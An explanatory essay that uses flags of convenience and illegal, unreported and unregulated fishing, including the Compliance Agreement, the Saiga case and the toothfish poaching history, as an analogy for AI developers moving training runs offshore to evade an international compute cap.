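# Flags of convenience and illegal fishing as an analogy for relocating AI training offshore

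## The analogy and the background it needs

A flag of convenience is the flag of a State with little real connection to a ship's owner, which the owner chooses for lower costs or lighter rules. Merchant shipowners have used such flags for decades, and fishing companies use them to avoid catch limits that other States have agreed on. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect developers to evade an international limit on AI training in the same way, by moving their work to a State outside the agreement. But governments have spent a long time devising ways to act against ships that escape these limits, and some of those methods might work for AI.

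### Ships, training runs and the States behind them

A ship can fly the flag of one country and belong to a company from another. The country whose flag it flies, called the flag State, registers the ship, and its law governs the ship on the high seas, the waters beyond any coastal State's territorial sea and exclusive economic zone. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) lets each State set its own conditions for granting ships its nationality, but requires a "genuine link" between the State and the ship. A ship must sail under only one flag. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, describes this rule as a safeguard, because a ship with several nationalities might evade every State's jurisdiction.

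UNCLOS gives a flag State "exclusive" jurisdiction over its ships on the high seas in all but exceptional cases. *Flag States* (2015), a chapter published by Oxford University Press, instead calls this jurisdiction "primary", meaning that the flag State makes and enforces the rules for its ships there, with some limited exceptions. Closer to shore, the flag State shares that power with the coastal State.

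For AI, the activity in question is the training run, the computation that produces a model from data. The developer takes the place of the shipowner. Its home State is where it is based, and the host State is where the chips are located. If a Californian company trains a model in a data centre in the Gulf, its home State is the United States and the host State is a Gulf monarchy.

Nobody registers a training run, and it has no nationality. Its closest equivalent to a flag State is the host State, where the training takes place, because States ordinarily claim jurisdiction over what happens on their territory. The analogy is loose, because an owner can change a ship's flag without moving the ship, the crew or the head office, whereas a developer that wants a new host State has to get working chips in another country. If the developer remains incorporated in its old home State, that State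 can still give it orders.

### Why a State outside a treaty owes it nothing

The escape depends on a basic rule of international law, set out in Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third State (one that is not a party to it) without that State's consent. A scholarly commentary, *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of States and describes it as the negative side of the principle that parties must keep their agreements.

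The commentary adds that the rule has exceptions. A State can accept an obligation under a treaty it has not joined, and a treaty rule can bind outsiders once it becomes customary law. These exceptions would do little to bind outsiders to a new limit on AI training, because the first still requires their consent and a new rule would have had little time to become custom.

Suppose ten States agree by treaty on a catch limit for a tuna stock on the high seas. Each must hold the vessels under its own flag to the limit. A company in one of the ten registers its vessel in an eleventh State that has not joined the treaty (a non-party). The limit does not bind the eleventh State, and the other ten have no general power to police its vessel on the high seas. The company has not broken the treaty either, because the treaty imposes duties only on States. This can lead to what is known in fisheries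 law as illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing.

### What a compute cap would say

The AI counterpart of the catch limit is a compute cap, an agreed upper limit on the computation that a training run may use. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, 2025) is a detailed draft of an agreement with such a cap. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, released it in November 2025.

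Article IV of the draft sets these limits:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden. Each party promises not to conduct such runs and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the party must report the run in advance to a technical body, with its code, its data and an estimate of its size. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing, on site.
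- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Post-training, the further training of a model after its first large run, has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Any new training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.

The technical body could authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and could revise the thresholds, subject to a veto by either of the two powers.

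These numbers lie well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have been illegal. MIRI's later overview, *Summary*, cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Every leading developer would therefore have a motive to look for a way around the limits.

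The draft supports the cap with a hardware rule. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly half a million dollars in 2025, must be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about two years without a pause, and longer in practice because chips rarely work at their peak. The same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in little more than a week. The hardware rule therefore protects the ban fairly well, but the reporting duty at the lower threshold depends more on honesty and other kinds of detection.

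A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10^21, which is below the draft's monitoring threshold. The draft restricts research on training methods for this reason. The trend matters for relocation because a non-party would need fewer chips each year to be useful to a developer.

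Before the MIRI text, Miotti's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), set a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP. Under this draft, each State party would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above that threshold. Because the prohibition covers more than development, a party would have to keep such a model out of its own market even if the developer had moved training offshore to escape the ban.

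Scher and colleagues recognise the non-party problem. They think a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest competitor caught up, probably in a couple of years. They note that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that North Korea did so after leaving it. Their draft would deny non-parties AI chips and the equipment to make them. Sanctions could follow and, as a last resort, so could cyber or military action against a facility. According to MIRI's summary, the draft does not require members to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to enforce it.

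No international compute cap is in force as of October 2026, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Existing compute thresholds are domestic or, in the case of the European Union's AI Act, regional. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies them as single-jurisdiction rules and treats a multilateral treaty with inspectors as a scenario. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) takes its examples of international coordination from the G7's Hiroshima Process, the AI summits, a memorandum between the American and British AI safety institutes, and a proposed network of such institutes. None of these limits the size of a training run. Any claim about how developers would behave under a cap is therefore a forecast, and the history of illegal fishing under flags of convenience is part of the evidence for it.

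### Who makes the comparison, and why

Regulatory arbitrage is a common worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as firms relocating to avoid stricter rules and counts it among the problems that countries find harder to address without strong coordination. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala illustrates it with merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, under another jurisdiction. Developers have used the same prospect to argue against regulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which is sceptical of such claims, OpenAI has warned that arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The warning may be true, but a company that would be subject to the rules has an interest in making it, which is a reason to ask for evidence.

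*Offshore*, Brian Nussbaum's 2023 article for the law and security site Lawfare, mentions flags of convenience by name. Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst who teaches at the University at Albany, uses offshore finance as his main comparison and gives ships a single paragraph. He imagines a firm that wants to swing a neighbouring country's election with machine-written misinformation. In his example, a holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from Ireland in a leased Brazilian data centre, and the profits go to Guernsey. He then points out that ships are massive and easy to track, yet their owners have built a worldwide system for escaping regulation. He argues that the owners of something virtual should be even harder to constrain.

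The step from ships to software is weaker than it looks. Shipowners never needed their ships to be hard to track, because registering a ship in Panama is legal. They escaped regulation through the law of the flag, and an asset that is hard to find is not necessarily easy to bring under a different law. Nussbaum's example also concerns the use of a finished model, which takes far less hardware than making one. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are physical objects, as ships are. He grants that the most effective systems were, when he wrote, large, costly and in the hands of firms with much to lose. His pessimism depends on models becoming smaller and spreading to less constrained organisations, which is a reasonable expectation but does not follow from the comparison with ships.

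The economist Gale Pooley uses the phrase approvingly in *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, a Human Progress essay that first appeared in The Daily Economy in July 2025. He welcomes "flags of convenience" for AI as competition between governments. Pooley notes that the United States registered half of the world's shipping capacity in the 1950s and registers 0.57 per cent today, and he asks whether federal licensing would cause a similar decline in American AI. He names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as the new havens.

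He is arguing against licensing in one country, so he does not directly address a treaty. Most of the attractions he lists, such as low taxes and quick incorporation, matter more to a start-up than to a company that needs somewhere to run tens of thousands of chips. Estonia is also an odd choice, because it belongs to the European Union and the EU's AI Act applies there. Still, the essay is useful evidence that some people would regard a State that took in relocating developers as doing the world a service, and that a government that wanted to do so would have plenty of arguments to use.

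### The argument in numbered premises

Neither Nussbaum nor Pooley sets the reasoning out step by step. Applied to a compute cap, it needs three premises:

1. A firm can change the jurisdiction it answers to, and can do so cheaply.
2. Some lax State, or some State outside the treaty, will take the firm in.
3. After the move the firm keeps its suppliers and its customers.

If all three hold, the firm escapes the treaty and stays in business. Writers who look to the sea for remedies add a constructive claim:

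4. The measures that attack premise 3 at sea would also work on AI.

The pessimistic conclusion fails if any one of the first three premises fails. Premise 2 requires very little, because a single willing State is enough, and a treaty with nearly universal membership could still leave one. Premise 3 is the one that the treaty's members can attack without the outsider's consent, because they decide what may enter their own ports and markets and what their own companies may export. *AI regulation*, a law article, models the contest between a government and technology companies as a game and gives the government this option. Once companies have evaded a local rule, the government can tolerate the evasion or switch to rules that reach across borders.

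*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version of claim 4. It proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than firms, for compliance with minimum standards. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. One model for the organisation is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also cites the IMO, as a body that monitors whether States adopt good rules. Trager and colleagues would go further and make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a State that traded freely with an uncertified jurisdiction could not keep its own certificate. They report that requiring enforcement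 provisions in domestic law has worked well in some areas of maritime regulation.

They also concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and claim 4 is most open to challenge on this point. An inspector can detain a cargo of fish at the quay, but a model's weights, the file of numbers that a training run produces, can cross a border over a network. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the IMO among existing systems of international oversight but concludes that AI governance cannot simply replicate them.

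The standard for success would also have to be different. A fish stock can survive some poaching, so a measure that halves illegal fishing helps considerably. Scher and colleagues want to prevent an event that, in their view, must not happen even once, anywhere. A measure that stopped nine out of ten relocating developers might still fail to achieve that, though it could be enough for a cap meant only to slow the field down.

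## How a shipowner chooses a flag

The first premise of the argument is largely true at sea. A shipowner can cheaply change the jurisdiction that governs a vessel. The work is mostly paperwork, and several small States have made a business of registering foreign-owned ships.

### A change of flag, step by step

A Greek owner who wants to move a bulk carrier from Malta's register to Liberia's first needs a company to own the ship. Owners commonly put each ship in its own company so that one ship's creditors cannot easily reach the rest of the fleet. According to the maritime law service i-law, Liberia's main register takes seagoing vessels of more than 500 net tons owned by a Liberian citizen or national. The nationality condition excludes almost nobody, because the owner can meet it by forming a Liberian company. She can also register a foreign company in Liberia as a "foreign maritime entity".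 The shipping news site SAFETY4SEA explains in *LISCR requirements for maintaining a valid foreign maritime entity* that such a company must stay in good standing both in Liberia and in its own jurisdiction.

Liberian companies must also keep records of their shareholders and beneficial owners (the people who control and profit from them), according to the Chambers legal guide *Shipping 2026* (2026), though this is a lighter duty than publishing those records.

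The company then applies for registration and proves that it owns the ship and that no lender has a registered claim on it. The procedure is similar elsewhere. In *Provisional Registration*, the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore asks for a clean transcript from the old register, issued no more than three days before the change of flag. If the transcript is late, the owner can give a written undertaking instead.

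The next step is a survey. Article 94 of UNCLOS requires a qualified surveyor to examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. Registers usually leave this work to classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships against technical standards. If a reputable society already covers the ship, the owner has recent certificates to show, so the survey need not delay the change of flag for long.

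The owner pays the fee, the old register deletes the ship and issues a deletion certificate, and the new register issues a provisional certificate of registry. On its *Vessel Registration* page, the Liberian registry advertises a same-day response, "instant registration", applications by email with "no originals ever", and a provisional certificate with the same legal status as the permanent one. These are sales claims, but they show that registers compete on speed and convenience.

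Article 92 of UNCLOS forbids a ship to change its flag during a voyage or in a port of call, unless there is a real transfer of ownership or a change of registry. A ship that uses two or more flags according to convenience may not claim any of them. These rules stop a captain from switching between flags as needed, but they do not stop an owner from re-registering the ship.

### Who runs the registers, and who gains

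Panama began registering foreign-owned ships in the 1910s. In the 1920s American owners moved passenger liners to its register, partly to serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia set up its register in 1948 with American help. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) describes how the registers of Panama, Liberia and Honduras grew after the Second World War because they offered lower taxes and lighter rules. Trade unions objected that such registers weakened control over safety and working conditions.

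An American company, LISCR LLC, still manages Liberia's ship register. Its head office is in Virginia, and Chambers describes it as a Delaware-based company that is the Liberian government's sole manager of both the ship register and the corporate register. A shipowner can therefore use one firm to get the ship's nationality and to set up the company that owns the ship.

The owner saves on tax, because open registers generally charge by tonnage and don't tax foreign owners' profits. She may also save on crew, since the new flag State's labour laws may not require the wages or conditions of a traditional maritime country. The State earns fees, which are sometimes very small. About 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade joined the Cook Islands register in 2024, yet Cavalcanti de Mello Filho reports projected revenue from the whole register of only NZD 66,000 a year. Even if those 50 ships had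 paid all of it, that would be about NZD 1,300 each. He infers that such a State has little to lose by cooperating and that diplomats should approach it politely. A gloomier reading is that a State may accept troublesome ships for almost nothing.

The business as a whole is enormous. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a set of statistics from the United Nations' trade and development body, measures fleets in deadweight tons (dwt), the weight that ships can carry. On 1 January 2026 the world fleet came to 2.5 billion dwt, divided as follows among the three largest registers:

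| Register | Capacity (million dwt) | Share of world fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | about 18% |
| Panama | 350 | about 14% |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | about 13% |

A year earlier, Liberia had 17.4 per cent and Panama 15.2 per cent, according to *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World*, so Liberia's lead is growing. The owners are based elsewhere. Greek companies own the most tonnage, at 397 million dwt, followed by Chinese companies with 377 million and Japanese companies with 243 million. Yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the shipping research institute ISL.

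ISL's title refers to the ten largest open registers. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho puts the share of the merchant fleet under flags of convenience at more than 70 per cent. The two figures are probably based on different lists of registers, but by either figure most of the world's merchant tonnage sails under a flag open to foreigners.

### The genuine link

UNCLOS does not define the "genuine link" or attach a penalty to its absence. Article 94 is more specific about what the flag State must do once it has registered a ship. It must:

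- keep a register, and exercise effective control over the ship in administrative, technical and social matters;
- ensure that the ship is seaworthy and that its master and crew are qualified;
- follow the generally accepted international regulations;
- hold an inquiry into serious accidents on the high seas.

Another State that has clear grounds to believe the flag State is neglecting these duties may report the facts to it, and the flag State must then investigate. Whether the flag State is also liable for the consequences of its neglect is a separate question.

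The leading judgment on the link between a ship and its flag State is *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999), from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Guinea had arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that supplied fuel at sea, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines brought a claim as its flag State. Guinea replied that the ship had no valid registration, because the arrest came after the provisional certificate ran out on 12 September 1997 and before the date of the permanent one, 28 November. The tribunal rejected this argument because Saint Vincent had consistently acted as the flag State, the ship had "Kingstown" painted on its stern, and Guinea had raised no doubts until late in the case.

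Guinea also argued that Saint Vincent had no genuine link with the ship, because it had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator, and that Guinea could therefore refuse to recognise the ship's nationality. ITLOS rejected this argument, relying on the drafting history. In 1956 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, had proposed making a genuine link a condition for other States to recognise a ship's nationality. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas kept the link but dropped the words about recognition, and UNCLOS did the same. The tribunal concluded that the link requirement is meant to make flag States perform their duties better and does not give other States grounds to challenge a registration. It added that Guinea had in any case failed to prove that the link was missing.

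After this ruling, a State that distrusts a ship's flag can complain to the flag State but cannot treat the ship as stateless. An owner with valid papers can rely on them almost everywhere on the high seas, however weak her connection to the State that issued them.

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks the tribunal conflated two questions. He argues that even when a registration is valid, other States may refuse to respect the flag State's exclusive jurisdiction if that State is plainly unwilling to control its ships. He also reads the drafting history differently. El Salvador proposed the 1958 deletion because it feared for States' sovereignty over their own registers, and no other delegation commented on the provision in the plenary. He also finds older cases of refusal. In 1826 Britain authorised the seizure of armed Greek merchant ships because the Greek authorities could not control them,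 and in 1854 France declined to recognise a Swiss maritime flag.

The distinction is reasonable, but the old cases don't fit it perfectly. Britain described the Greeks as willing but unable, whereas he wants unwillingness to be the test. He concedes that unwillingness is hard to prove and recommends starting with a report under Article 94 and diplomatic contact. ITLOS relied on its *Saiga* reasoning again in a later case, the *M/V Virginia G*.

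Governments once tried to define the link by treaty. The United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships (1986) would have required national participation in either the ownership or the crewing of ships. It needs 40 States with at least 25 per cent of world tonnage to enter into force, but forty years later it has only 15 parties. Liberia, which has the largest open register, joined in 2005, but most of the other parties have small fleets. The States with the most to lose from stricter conditions could avoid them by not joining the convention, as a State could do with a compute cap.

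### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument about flags goes wrong because people use the following terms as if they meant the same thing.

| Term | What it means | Does the ship have a nationality? |
|---|---|---|
| Open registry | A register that accepts ships owned by foreigners | Yes |
| Flag of convenience | The flag of a State with little real connection to the owner, who chose it for lower cost or lighter rules | Yes |
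| Fraudulent registry | An operation that issues papers in a State's name without that State's authority | No, unless another State has validly registered it |
| Stateless vessel | A ship that no State has validly registered, or that has lost its registration | No |

Suppose the Greek owner's bulk carrier now flies the flag of Liberia, an open registry, and its papers are genuine. If the owner chose Liberia for the tax treatment, the ship is flying a flag of convenience, even though it meets every safety convention and is in excellent condition.

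Recent sanctioned tankers are harder to classify. The "shadow fleet" is a loose name for mostly old ships with obscure owners that carry sanctioned oil, chiefly from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026) traces the fleet's rapid growth to the price cap that Western governments put on Russian oil in December 2022. The report cites a shipbroker's estimate of 1,140 such tankers in August 2025, more than 18 per cent of the world's tanker fleet.

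Many of these ships have had valid registrations. In 2018 Gabon authorised Intershipping Services, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, to run its register. By 2024 the shadow fleet had made it the fastest-growing register in the world by tonnage, according to Cavalcanti de Mello Filho. The EU and Britain sanctioned the company in July 2025, with no visible effect on its operations by the time he wrote. Comoros, which had also registered such ships, withdrew its private operators' authority and had the government issue certificates again. The shipping journal Lloyd's List calls a flag State that knowingly enables this traffic a "flag of deceit", even though the papers are genuine.

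Some registries are fraudulent. Windward, a maritime data company, identified 22 of them in the second quarter of 2026, as The Maritime Executive reports in *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026). Some use the name of a State that has no international ship register, such as Syria or Myanmar, and others imitate a real register. In 2025 one operator promoted a register for Matthew Island, an uninhabited island in the Pacific. Other ships claim a legitimate flag without going through any registry. A falsely flagged ship is stateless, and Article 110 of UNCLOS lets a warship board a vessel that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality.

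The tanker *Phoenix*, described in *Your Papers, Please* (2026), an article in The Maritime Executive, has been through nearly all of these categories. Also known as the *Boracay* and by at least seven other names, it has flown the flags of Hong Kong, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, St Kitts and Nevis, Mongolia, Gabon and Djibouti. It also flew Benin's flag, though Benin had never registered it. French commandos boarded the ship, and it left French detention in October 2025. By January 2026 it was on Russia's register.

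Russia's flag does not fit the usual idea of a flag of convenience. Sovcomflot, a shipping company that the Russian government controls, owns roughly half of the tankers that have returned to the Russian flag, so the link between owner and flag is genuine. After Western pressure took away the tankers' lax flags, Russia offered them more protection, including state-backed insurance and sometimes a naval escort. The Maritime Executive counts 68 other tankers that made the same move within eight months.

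The pressure appears to be working on the Russian shadow fleet but not on falsely flagged ships worldwide. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank, found that the number of falsely flagged ships in the shadow fleet fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026. FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026), which reports the study, says that authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in European or British waters in the first half of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the number of falsely flagged vessels of all kinds listed by the IMO rose from 470 at the end of 2025 to 580 by mid-2026, according to PortNews' *Windward finds 22 fraudulent ship registries as false-flag fleet hits 580* (2026). Schuler's *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (2026) gives a later count of 587.

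Iran is probably part of the explanation. Windward estimates that about 430 tankers work in the Iranian trade and that 62 per cent of them, about 267 ships, fly false flags. In the second quarter it tracked 275 tankers in total under fraudulent registries. If the two figures are comparable, most falsely flagged tankers now work in the Iranian trade, which European boarding parties seldom encounter.

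In April 2026 the IMO approved guidelines meant to make ship registration more transparent and curb fraud. While they were still in preparation, UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) described them as non-mandatory.

### Are open registers lax?

Defenders of open registers have good evidence for their complaint that critics judge the whole group by its worst members. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, scores flag States on 19 criteria, including their ratification of the main conventions and their ships' record in port inspections. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers (the Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama) each have at most one negative mark in the latest table. Shipowners use these flags and so have an interest in that result, but Cavalcanti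 de Mello Filho, who has no such stake, also treats Liberia and the Marshall Islands as responsible flag States. He argues that a small country can control a large fleet through a few offices abroad, reputable classification societies and the power to strike a bad ship off the register. Some major open registers have used that power against shadow-fleet tankers.

So it is wrong to call all flags of convenience lax. That does less to address the worry about escape, because a shipowner avoiding strict rules needs only one willing register. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho himself observes that when the major flags threw out shadow-fleet ships, they created a business opportunity for registers such as Gabon's. Liberia and Panama improved their own fleets by being strict, but the worst ships moved to other registers.

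Even a respectable register can help an owner avoid a rule, as in the case of scrapping. The European Union requires ships under its members' flags to be dismantled at yards on an approved EU list. The requirement depends on the ship's flag, so an owner, or a dealer who has bought the ship for scrap, can avoid it by moving the ship to a flag outside the EU shortly before scrapping. Liberia offers a registration for this stage. The checklist in LISCR's *RLM-101A Green Ship Recycling* (2025) covers transfers from another flag for "a single last voyage for recycling", and the owner applies for registration and deletion on the same form.

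The link between ship and State is very thin here, but Liberia still sets conditions. It inspects the ship before registering it and requires an undertaking to provide a recycling plan, and it has joined the Hong Kong Convention, the international treaty on ship recycling. An owner who leaves an EU flag for Liberia's is still bound by recycling rules, but they are less demanding about the choice of yard. The checklist does not show how many owners come for that reason, since a ship may arrive from a flag that never had the EU rule. It does show that an owner can make this switch at one of the best-regarded open registers, and needs the new flag for only one voyage.

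## How fishing vessels escape catch limits

Merchant shipowners usually change flag to save money. Fishing companies also do it to escape the catch limits of regional fisheries management organisations (RFMOs). These are treaty bodies that set catch rules for a sea area or a fish stock and can bind only their members.

### Three categories of fishing

The standard definitions come from FAO (2001), in a voluntary International Plan of Action on illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing:

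- Illegal fishing takes place in a State's waters without its permission or against its laws. The term also covers vessels whose flag State belongs to an RFMO, if they break measures that bind that State or the relevant international law, and any other violation of national laws or international obligations.
- Unreported fishing means catches that a vessel fails to report, or misreports, to a national authority in breach of national law. Within an RFMO's area, it also means catches that a vessel fails to report, or misreports, in breach of the RFMO's procedures.
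- Unregulated fishing takes place in an RFMO's area, against its conservation measures, by a vessel that is stateless or flies the flag of a State outside the organisation. The same applies to vessels of a "fishing entity", a term that diplomats coined for Taiwan. The category also includes fishing in areas or for stocks without any conservation measures, if it is inconsistent with States' general duty to conserve marine life.

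A vessel flagged to one of the ten States that agreed on a limit for the tuna stock is fishing illegally if it exceeds its quota. If the skipper logs only half the catch, the other half is unreported. If the owner re-registers the vessel in the eleventh State, which has not joined the agreement, and the vessel catches the same fish in the same place, the fishing is unregulated.

Unregulated fishing matters most for the comparison with AI because, as FAO acknowledges in its plan, some of it may not violate international law. A training run that exceeds a compute cap could likewise be lawful in a country that has not joined the agreement setting the cap.

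The eleventh State still has some duties. Article 117 of UNCLOS requires every State to take the measures for its own nationals that are necessary for conservation on the high seas, or to cooperate with others in taking them. But the article states only a general principle, not a tonnage like the one the ten members have to enforce, and a government can argue for years about what that principle requires for one stock in one season.

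Whalers avoided catch limits this way long before FAO defined the practice. The International Whaling Commission sets quotas for its member States, and in the 1970s several operators avoided them by registering whaling ships in States outside the commission. The best known of these "pirate whalers", the *Sierra*, hunted in the Atlantic under the flags of Somalia and later Cyprus. Its crew processed the whales on board, so it didn't need a whaling station on shore, and much of the meat went to Japan. Japan was a member of the commission, so the quotas limited what its own whalers could kill, but they did not stop its importers from buying the *Sierra*'s meat. Japan banned whale imports from non-members in 1979. Attacks, rather than the import ban, ended the *Sierra*'s career. Activists rammed it off Portugal in July 1979, and saboteurs sank it in Lisbon harbour the following February.

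### Two treaties against reflagging

By 1992 governments wanted a quick way to stop fishing vessels from changing flag to avoid conservation rules. Their first attempt, FAO's *Draft Agreement on the Flagging of Vessels Fishing on the High Seas* (1993), had "flagging" in its title because the negotiators started with the grant of the flag. As Franckx, Lei and colleagues recount in *Technical Paper on the Implementation of the FAO Compliance Agreement* (2024), the negotiators tried to build on the genuine link between a vessel and its flag State, but soon ran into difficulties and gave up. The final text avoids interfering with a State's right to decide which vessels it registers.

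The FAO Conference approved the *Agreement to Promote Compliance with International Conservation and Management Measures*, usually called the Compliance Agreement, in November 1993. The agreement regulates permission to fish instead of registration. A party may register any vessel it likes, but it must not let the vessel fish on the high seas without an authorisation. The party may grant one only if it can control the vessel effectively, given its links to the vessel. Penalties must be heavy enough to take away the profits of a violation.

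The agreement also stops an owner who loses a licence in one member country from quickly getting a new one in another. If another State has suspended a vessel's authorisation for undermining conservation measures, a party must wait until the suspension ends before issuing its own. If the other State has withdrawn the authorisation, the party must wait three years.

But the waiting period does not apply if the vessel has a new owner who can prove that the old one has no remaining interest in it. Fishing companies often hide their beneficial owners, so this exception encourages sham sales. A party may also authorise the vessel if it decides, after considering the facts, that doing so would not undermine the agreement's purpose.

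A larger weakness is that the agreement binds only its parties. Nearly every duty in it begins with "each Party" or "no Party". Article VIII requires parties to encourage other States to join, to exchange information about those States' vessels, and to cooperate, within international law, so that those vessels do not undermine conservation, but it places no duties on the other States themselves. The agreement also needed 25 acceptances to enter into force, which took until April 2003. FAO's *Main features, obligations and benefits under the Agreement to Promote Compliance* (2025) counts 47 parties as of April 2025, including the European Union, or 73 when the States covered by the EU are counted.

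The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 goes further, though only for stocks that straddle the edge of a coastal State's waters or migrate over long distances. Under Article 8, only States that belong to the relevant RFMO, or agree to apply its measures, may have access to the fishery. Under Article 17, a State that does neither must still cooperate in conserving the stock and must not authorise its vessels to fish for it. The RFMO's members may also act to deter vessels that undermine their measures, as long as they stay within international law.

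If the eleventh State has ratified the Fish Stocks Agreement, it must accept the tuna treaty's catch limit or keep its vessels away from the tuna. But Articles 8 and 17 of the agreement bind only States that have ratified it, so a State that wants to sell its flag to tuna vessels now has to stay out of two treaties instead of one. Franckx and colleagues count 92 parties to the agreement, which leaves about half of the world's States outside it.

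They are pessimistic about the Compliance Agreement. Reflagging persists, and they suspect that too few States with high-seas fleets have joined, that some parties do not apply the rules at home, or both. They ask whether the agreement is "inherently defective" as a legal framework. The experts who reviewed their study in Paris in 2024 favoured making better use of the existing treaty, including regular assessments of how well flag States perform, and did not recommend a new one.

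### Patagonian toothfish

Patagonian toothfish, which restaurants sell as Chilean sea bass, lives around the sub-Antarctic islands of the Southern Ocean. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing in these waters, much like a regional fisheries management organization (RFMO). Several of its members had licensed toothfish fisheries, so they had a strong interest in stopping unlicensed fishing. In the mid-1990s, unlicensed vessels were catching several times as much toothfish as licensed ones.

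*Adapting to Regional Enforcement* (Österblom, Sumaila and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the history of this fishery from public records such as CCAMLR documents, court cases and inspection reports. It lists 147 suspected incidents at sea from 1995 to 2009, involving 72 identified vessels. It divides those years into three periods because CCAMLR's estimates of the illegal catch rose and fell in three waves. The flag percentages below cover only incidents in which the flag is known.

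| Period | Incidents | Main flags | Where the catch came ashore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 39 | Argentina 24%, Belize 21%, Chile 16%, Panama 13%, Portugal 11% | Mauritius 69%, Walvis Bay in Namibia 23% |
| 2000–2004 | 41 | Uruguay 23%, Russia 13% | Mauritius 36%, Walvis Bay 21%, first East Asian ports |
| 2005–2009 | 67 | Togo 38%, Equatorial Guinea 23%, China 8%, North Korea 8% | Only one recorded landing of toothfish |

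Argentina, Chile, Uruguay and Russia were members of CCAMLR and bound by its measures, so their vessels were fishing illegally as FAO defines the term. Togo and Equatorial Guinea were not members, so fishing by vessels under their flags on the high seas was unregulated and beyond the reach of CCAMLR's inspectors. China joined CCAMLR only after the incidents involving vessels under its flag.

The owners are much harder to identify than the flags. Österblom and colleagues report that complex company structures, often partly registered in tax havens, commonly hid the owners. The officers' nationality is an indirect clue to ownership. In the first period, 56 per cent of the officers with a known nationality were Spanish and 22 per cent were Chilean. In the second, Spanish officers appeared in every incident with information on officers. Yet Spain is not among the flag States the study lists for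 either period. This evidence is limited, because fewer than four incidents in ten had any information about officers, and a Spanish captain does not prove a Spanish owner. By the early 2000s there were signs of growing Asian involvement in both the vessels and the trade.

Some operators were well organised. In 2002 Australia caught two Russian-flagged vessels, the *Lena* and the *Volga*. The *Volga* case reached ITLOS, and the proceedings revealed that the vessel had worked in a fleet of at least seven. An oil tanker allegedly supplied the fleet, which also received detailed information on the position of Australian patrol ships. The *Lena*'s master suggested that the operators had sacrificed the *Lena* and the *Volga*, their oldest vessels, to save the more valuable ones.

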